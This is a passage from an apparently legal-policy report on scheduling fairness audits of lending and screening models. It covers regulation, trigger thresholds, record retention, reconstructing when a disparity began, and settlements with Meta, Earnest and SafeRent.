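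In May 2026 the state replaced the act with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the assessments. The new act centres on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. These may help an applicant who was refused because of a mistake in the file, but they are little use for finding a disparity, because one applicant's explanation does not show a group's approval rates.

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes planned in advance. Article 72 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, but Liu points out that the Act does not specify which findings should lead to a review. Galdón-Clavell (2026) observes in *Applied and Filtered* that the monitoring duty falls on the provider, although the organisation that uses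 the system holds much of the data on who was accepted. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and Galdón-Clavell gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Rules that require new evidence when the system changes prompt a test when the lender's own decisions could do harm, but they have three weaknesses. First, they don't respond when the system stays the same but the people it is used on change. In the southern suburbs of Cook County, the measure of unfairness moved by nearly a fifth while no assessed value changed. Second, they let the firm judge which changes are substantial, and a firm can split one large change into several small ones. Third, a firm that rents its software may not know that the supplier has changed it.

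### Rules that name no date

Under Regulation B, a lender may give points for an applicant's age only if its scoring system meets a standard of statistical soundness and treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. The lender has to revalidate the system periodically, but the regulation sets no interval. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) carried over the earlier rules without adding substantive duties.

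Revalidation checks how well a model predicts, and a model can keep predicting well while a disparity grows. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks, describes a model with 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. If the economy worsens, the ratio may fall to 30 to 1, which doubles the default rate at that score from 1.6% to 3.2%. Model developers would often still call the model valid because higher scores still mean lower risk. If this happened in only one group, the model would no longer be calibrated by group but might still pass a check of how it ranks risk.

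Bank supervisors have moved further from fixed dates. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty model. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the data available. Validation generally comes before first use, and monitoring should account for changes in products, clients and market conditions.

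The guidance does not bind banks. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote reserves their power to act on violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the old figure was $1 billion and that the new guidance omits the detailed material on early warning metrics. The law firm suggests that banks review policies with fixed validation cycles. According to a footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC had already told small banks that the old guidance did not require annual model validation.

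The guidance defines model risk in financial terms, so a bank could follow all of it and never calculate an adverse impact ratio. As a result, a bank's own written schedule has become more important, because an examiner may have no other deadline to hold the bank to.

On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin, which contained the most practical advice on frequency. Under the bulletin, a bank was to report on its model as often as it made enough loans for a valid statistical analysis, which meant every month or quarter for a large lender and every 6 to 12 months or longer for a small one. A bank that used a model in a new market was to check it beforehand or soon afterwards, for example within three months.

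The OCC also separated reports on applicants, which a bank can produce almost immediately, from reports on repayment, which may not show a borrower's quality for 18 to 24 months. It recommended keeping a log of events, such as changes in lending strategy, that might explain a shift in the figures. Lenders can still follow this advice and easily adapt it to fairness tests.

### Letting the market set the date

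Liu argues that changes in the market, rather than fixed dates, should determine when fairness audits happen. The argument applies where a model values different segments of a market, learns from data shaped by earlier values, and keeps its outputs fixed while the segments change at different speeds. Liu's examples include credit pricing. In property tax, house prices alone are enough to predict whether fairness will improve or worsen between reassessments. A court or watchdog could therefore use public sales records to decide when an audit is due, and the assessor could not delay it.

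Lending has no equally good index. Unemployment figures by state or industry are probably the closest public measure of changes in applicants' ability to repay. Even in property tax, nobody knows how far prices would have to move before an audit was worth its cost. A trigger would also fire when price changes made the tax fairer, as they did in the southern suburbs.

Galdón-Clavell's evidence comes from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. Its staff then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%.

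A gap between two rates tends to shrink when the overall rate falls, so the ratio is a useful check. If women had the lower rate in both years, their rate was about 0.7 times the men's in 2017 and about 0.87 times in 2022. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would have flagged the process in 2017 but not in 2022. Galdón-Clavell cannot tell whether the process became fairer or whether more competition for each vacancy changed the mix of candidates. The records also lack the gender of 24% of candidates.

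No one documented any retraining during those five years, but the agency had no access to the platform's matching logic, so TalentClue could have changed it without the agency knowing. In that case, a rule requiring a new audit after each modification would have had no effect.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that the organisation using a system should track fairness indicators continuously, alongside periodic independent audits, assessments before launch and investigations of incidents. Independent auditors could later use the tracking records. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms and would benefit from more demand for evaluation. The data still support the narrower claim that a five-year-old audit would have been badly out of date.

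### False triggers, cost and small lenders

Suppose the example lender, with 600 protected and 4,000 control applicants a quarter, orders a full test whenever its quarterly ratio falls below 0.80. If the true ratio stays at 0.833, about 17% of quarterly ratios will fall below 0.80 by chance, and the lender would order at least one needless test in about half of all years. The same trigger would detect a large fall in the true ratio, to 0.733, in about 97% of quarters.

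A change in the applicants can be easier to detect than a change in the decisions. When gig workers rose from 50% to 65% of protected applicants in the earlier example, the approval rate for protected applicants fell from 50% to 44%. Between two quarters, that fall is about 2.1 standard errors, which could occasionally happen by chance, while the rise in the share of gig workers is 5.3 standard errors.

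The lender has to look within each group, however. If a quarter of control applicants do gig work throughout, the share among all 4,600 applicants rises only from 28% to 30%. The usual measure may also be too insensitive. Lenders often summarise a change in their applicants with a stability index:

Stability index = sum over applicant types of (later share − earlier share) × ln(later share ÷ earlier share)

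A common rule of thumb is to ignore index values below 0.10. The protected group's index in this example is 0.09, so a lender that followed the rule would do nothing while its ratio fell from 0.833 to 0.733.

Full tests cost money, particularly if an outsider runs them, and a lender that has to run one at every alarm will be tempted to set its alarm thresholds too high. The lender can reduce this problem by first having an analyst recalculate approval rates by job type and model version, which takes little time, and running the full test only if this check confirms a change.

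Small lenders have a harder problem because they collect data slowly. Distinguishing a ratio of 0.75 from 0.80 with reasonable power takes about 1,960 protected applicants. The example lender receives that many in about ten months, but a lender with 100 a quarter would need almost five years, during which its model and applicants would change.

Such a lender can still test each update by running the old and new versions on the same applicants, which takes far fewer people. It can also pool results with other lenders that use the same supplier's model. New York's law allows similar pooling, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. A small lender should therefore publish its own approval counts beside the pooled ratio, even if they are too few to support a conclusion on their own.

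The most serious objection is that the lender controls its own triggers, because it also pays for the test and may face a lawsuit over the result. To reduce this problem, it can write down every measure and threshold before the period starts and include at least one public statistic that it does not produce. It can also log each trigger that fired and what it did next, so that an examiner can see which alarms it dismissed.

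### A schedule for the example lender

The schedule below uses all three ways of setting the date. A full test includes the ratio and approval gap for every group (with confidence intervals), the repayment measures, and a check of the inputs for proxies. The thresholds suit the example lender's figures, and another lender would need to set its own from its past data.

| What makes a test due | Threshold | What the lender runs | Deadline |
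|---|---|---|---|
| End of a quarter | None | Approval rates, ratio and gap for each model version | 30 days |
| End of a year | None | Full test on the year's applicants, with an outside reviewer and a search for less discriminatory alternatives | 90 days |
| Model update | More than 1.1% of decisions in either group differ from the last fully tested version | Full test of the new version | Before release |
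| New input, product or region | Any | Full test on the closest available applicants, then a check on the first real ones | Before launch, and again within three months |
| Change in applicants | Share of a job type in the protected group rises five points since the last full test | Approval rates by job type, then a full test if the ratio has fallen | 30 days |
| Change in the economy | Unemployment rises one point within six months in a state with at least a tenth of applicants | The same check, plus early missed payments by group | 30 days |

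The annual test pools four quarters because the equivalence test with a lower limit of 0.80 was inconclusive on one quarter's data. If the lender found the same ratio of 0.833 among a year's 2,400 protected and 16,000 control applicants, the 90% interval would run from 0.804 to 0.863 and the lender would narrowly pass. A passing average for the year could still include a bad quarter, so the lender also needs the quarterly figures and the triggers.

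In the earlier example, each monthly update refuses three more of the same 600 protected applicants. If the lender passed a full test in January, the additional refusals reach nine in April, or 1.5% of the group. April's version therefore needs a full test before release, when the ratio on those applicants would still be 0.81.

The lender drops the new versions and goes back to the one it tested in January. In July a large employer closes, and gig workers make up 65% of protected applicants for the rest of the year. The lender has changed nothing, so the rule about updates does not apply. At the end of September the lender finds that the share of gig workers has risen 15 points, three times the threshold. It has approved 264 protected applicants in the quarter, 36 fewer than before the closure. If it had waited for the annual test, it would have found the change a quarter later. The share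 would cross a five-point threshold by chance in about 4% of quarters, but the lender's first response is only to check approval rates.

The unemployment trigger might have fired sooner, but only if the closure was big enough to change the statewide figure. No trigger in the table would fire if protected applicants the lender had refused became more likely to repay while their scores stayed the same. To cover that case, the lender would have to add a yearly sample of loans to applicants below its cutoff.

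## Reconstructing a past period and ordering a remedy

Suppose the example lender had no such schedule and tested its home loan model only in January and December. Each test covered one month, with about 200 protected and 1,333 control applicants. The ratio was 0.91 in January, which passes the four-fifths rule, and 0.72 in December, which fails it. If a refused applicant sues or a state agency investigates, someone has to work out when the ratio fell, because the number of people owed a remedy depends on that date.

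The enforcer should first check that the tests really disagree. They may have compared different groups, or one may have left out applicants whom a preliminary rule had already rejected. The difference could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.04 for January and from 0.61 to 0.85 for December, so both include 0.82. If the underlying ratio had never changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. That probability is low enough to justify examining the months in between, but it doesn't show when any change happened.

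### Records that let an examiner rebuild the year

An examiner can calculate monthly ratios from a list of decisions and dates. To find out why a ratio changed, the examiner also has to rerun old versions of the model.

| Record | What the examiner can do with it | Does Regulation B require the lender to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's inputs, including credit report data from that day | Score the same person with any version | Yes |
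| The decision, its date and the reasons given | Calculate approval rates by month | Yes |
| The score | Check a rerun against the original result | Probably, as recorded information used in evaluating the application |
| The model version, cutoff and other rules in force | Match each decision to a version | The rule does not mention them |
| Archived models, with the code that prepares their inputs | Rerun past decisions | The rule does not mention them |
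| Race and sex | Compare groups | Only if the lender has them, for example because the law made it collect them |

Before relying on an archived model, the examiner should rerun it on the applications it originally scored and compare the results with the logged scores. If they differ, the reconstruction is missing something, such as a data source that the lender has since replaced.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. For business credit the period is generally 12 months, and it can be as short as 60 days if the business had revenue above $1 million. A lender that decides mechanically from data entered into a computer may keep only that data.

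These periods are short compared with the time applicants have to sue. Congress extended the limit for credit discrimination suits from two years to five, and the CFPB said in 2011 that it might lengthen the retention period to match, but the period is still 25 months. A lender that refused someone in January 2026 could delete the file in March 2028, although that person could sue until January 2031. The retention period is closer to the limit for private suits under the Fair Housing Act, which is two years.

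A lender that learns it is under investigation, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the credit statute, must keep its records until the matter ends. But it may already have overwritten the model that made the decisions. A court or agency that expects to examine a changing model should therefore order the lender to preserve every version immediately.

### What the self-test privilege protects

Regulation B also lets a lender withhold the results of some of its own tests. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, neither an agency nor an applicant can use a privileged self-test to prove a violation of the credit statute. The privilege applies only if the lender ran the test voluntarily and specifically to check its compliance, and the test created information that nobody could derive from its loan files. The standard example is hiring people to pose as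 applicants.

The privilege does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which rules out a lender's monthly approval ratios. It probably would not cover a comparison of old and new model versions on past applicants either, because the results derive from those applicants' files. A lender that ran invented applications through its model would have a better claim to the privilege.

The privilege has other limits. If a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It also loses the privilege if it voluntarily publishes the results or uses them in its defence. The privilege does not apply in a case brought only under state law. An examiner may always ask whether the lender ran a self-test, what method it used and which dates it covered. Once a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted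 one, the results can help determine the penalty or remedy.

Lawyers may separately claim attorney-client privilege for an analysis they commissioned. The privilege would not protect the loan files, so an examiner who has them can calculate the same ratios.

### Dating the change

Suppose the example lender kept everything listed in the table and used three model versions during the year. It approved 60% of control applicants every month.

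| Version | Months in use | Monthly ratios | Protected applicants approved | Ratio for the version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–March | 0.91, 0.88, 0.91 | 324 of 600 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.97 |
| 2 | April–August | 0.81, 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.80 | 474 of 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.74–0.85 |
| 3 | September–December | 0.72, 0.75, 0.68, 0.72 | 344 of 800 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.78 |

No single month's data can show when the problem began, because every monthly interval includes 0.80. Pooling the months by version shows that version 1 was above 0.80 and version 3 was below it, but version 2 could have been on either side. On these figures alone, the lender would argue that the problem began in September, and the plaintiff would argue that it began in April.

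The archived models provide better evidence. Suppose the examiner runs version 1 on the 1,000 protected applicants whom version 2 scored. Version 1 would have approved 75 people whom version 2 refused, and refused 14 whom version 2 approved. The net loss of 61 approvals is about 6.5 standard errors, so chance is an implausible explanation. Version 1's ratio on these applicants would have been 0.89, almost the same as in the first quarter. The April update therefore caused nearly all of the fall, with the change in applicants contributing very little.

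The rerun shows when the ratio fell, but the enforcer still has to decide when the lender broke the law. If version 1 predicted repayment about as well as version 2, April is the better date, because the lender was already using a less discriminatory alternative when it released the update. If version 2 was substantially more accurate, the lender has a defence for April to August, and the examiner should compare version 3 with both earlier versions.

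A plaintiff might even argue for including January, because version 1 approved 36 fewer protected applicants than the control group's rate would predict, a shortfall of three standard deviations by the method in *Hazelwood*. But the plaintiff would then need an alternative to version 1 itself, and the lender's archive may not contain one.

If the lender had deleted version 1, the statistical case for April would be much weaker. Before letting the lender benefit from the deletion, a court should ask why it kept no copy, particularly if it deleted the model after learning of the investigation.

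### Counting the people affected

The number of affected applicants depends on the start date and on what the enforcer thinks should have happened instead. Suppose the examiner also reruns version 1 on everyone version 3 scored and on the control applicants.

| | Start in April | Start in September |
|---|---|---|
| Protected applicants scored | 1,800 | 800 |
| Protected applicants refused | 982 | 456 |
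| Approvals missing, compared with four fifths of the control group's rate | 46 | 40 |
| Approvals missing, compared with the control group's full rate | 262 | 136 |
| Refused protected applicants whom version 1 would have approved | 179 | 104 |
| Refused control applicants whom version 1 would have approved | 310 | 140 |

The start date hardly affects the shortfall measured against the four-fifths rule, because version 2 only just missed that threshold. The earlier date nearly doubles the shortfall measured against the control group's full rate. Neither calculation identifies the people who should have received loans, but the rerun does, finding 179 with the April start date and 104 with the September one.

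Some control applicants were also denied because of the updates, so the lender could invite all 489 people whom version 1 would have approved since April to apply again, whatever their race. Some will no longer qualify because their finances have changed. Under the CFPB's comments on self-tests, a lender need not offer these people credit, but another form of relief may be appropriate. The comments list compensation for out-of-pocket costs as one possible correction.

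### Meta's targets and four-monthly reports

Compensation covers past decisions, but to prevent another disparity, an order also has to cover models that the company has not built yet. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta did this by setting targets for outcomes.

The government alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing adverts to audiences that differed by race and sex from those the advertisers had made eligible, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied liability. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who saw an advert with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. Meta took users' sex from their profiles and estimated their race with a version of BISG, which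 uses surnames and addresses.

The parties had not yet agreed on numerical targets. If they had failed to agree, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and the government could have resumed its case. They agreed on targets in January 2023. Meta then had to report every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checked each report as an independent reviewer.

The table shows results for adverts that Meta displayed at least 300 times. The 2023 figures come from an earlier Guidehouse report, and the others from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

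| Share of adverts whose audience differed by estimated race by no more than | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met its targets for sex in the 2024 period, with 93.7% of adverts within the 10% limit against a target of 90.2%. The targets allowed a fifth of adverts to exceed the 10% limit for race. They covered four months at a time, so better months could offset a bad one.

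Guidehouse reproduced Meta's 2024 figures exactly, but from data that Meta had already totalled for each advert. To test the method, it had to create synthetic users. It found that the results were sensitive to the probability Meta required before assigning someone to a racial group, though it considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. The exact match is therefore stronger evidence for Meta's arithmetic than for its estimates of the audiences' racial make-up.

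Enforcement could also be slow. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and its remedy. The parties could start formal dispute resolution after two failed periods in a row, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. On the timetable of the published reports, a fault that began in May would lead to a first failed review at the end of October and a second around the start of March. The case could reach a judge about a year after the fault began.

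Court oversight and the duties to meet the targets and report on them lasted for the agreement's four-year term, which ended on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the last covering the summer of 2024. The page has no results for the five later four-month periods that ended before the settlement did.

Meta had also extended the system to job and credit adverts, but *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) describes that extension as voluntary.

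### Earnest's testing duties and SafeRent's validation

Massachusetts chose to regulate the lender's process in its $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, announced in July 2025. The state accused Earnest of never testing its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest's use of the "cohort default rate", the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law.

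Massachusetts could date its main allegations against Earnest without statistics. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office, Earnest's refinancing model used the college default rate until 13 September 2017, and each use was a violation. The lender's rule automatically rejecting applicants without at least a green card lasted until 30 June 2023. When a single input or rule causes the harm, a record of its removal can date the end of the violation better than any ratio.

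The settlement requires Earnest to:

- test its underwriting models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates in use and fair lending test results;
- record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and any later default;
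- keep documentation of its underwriting decisions for four years.

Earnest has up to 330 days to review its compliance, correct any problems and send the state its first report, followed by annual reports for three years. The state can request the underlying data. These duties would give an examiner most of what Regulation B leaves out, although four years is shorter than the five that applicants have to sue under federal credit law. The inventory is due only once a year unless the business changes materially, so a lender that retrains monthly should save each version on release.

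The settlement's examples of trigger events include changes in regulatory guidance and industry practice, but not a change in the applicants or the economy. Earnest could test on schedule and still go most of a year without detecting the effect of a large employer's closure. The settlement also bars all of Earnest's future models, including retrained ones, from using the college default rate or a school's rank. A model could learn a similar pattern from other inputs, so Earnest still needs the annual tests.

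The settlement in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, approved in November 2024, resolved a challenge to the company's tenant-screening score by Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. According to Liu, it requires a third party to validate any new score before SafeRent uses it. Liu classes this as a one-time check, which would not detect a disparity that developed after release. An enforcer who drafts a similar term should state that validation includes outcomes by group.

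### Correcting a model without using race

An enforcer or lender that finds a disparity might want to correct it by adjusting decisions for one group, a kind of correction the Supreme Court limited in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) passed. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Court ruled for them 5–4.

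The Court held that throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides a large statistical disparity, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller impact. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have required only good cause to doubt that the exams were necessary for the business.

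The Court distinguished this from considering, before anyone takes a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. By analogy, the distinction favours changing a lending model before its next use over changing the results of past decisions by race. The example lender would run the greatest risk if it set a lower cutoff for protected applicants or reopened only their refusals. It would be safer to return to version 1 for all new applicants and reconsider everyone whom version 1 would have approved. A critic could still object that racial results prompted the change, and the FTC's 2026 policy statement suggests that the agency would be sympathetic to that objection.

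One response, as in the monitorship of Upstart, is to use estimated race to measure a model's results but not to score applicants, and to make any correction before release, when no applicant has yet received a decision that it could reverse. A lender can also stop measuring disparities so that nobody can accuse it of acting on them, but it would then have little evidence to defend its model in a housing or state law case.

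Meta's system is harder to reconcile with *Ricci*, because it keeps steering results towards a demographic target while the adverts are running. It does not use a person's race or sex directly when it bids for an advert, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using them directly. A lender that adjusted approvals in this way would face a much more serious objection, because a refused applicant could say that the lender turned them down to balance the totals.

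The example lender's archive would help it answer such a claim. If the rerun shows that version 1 predicted repayment as well as version 3 and refused fewer protected applicants, the lender has evidence of an equally good alternative. New Haven lacked such evidence when it discarded its exam results.
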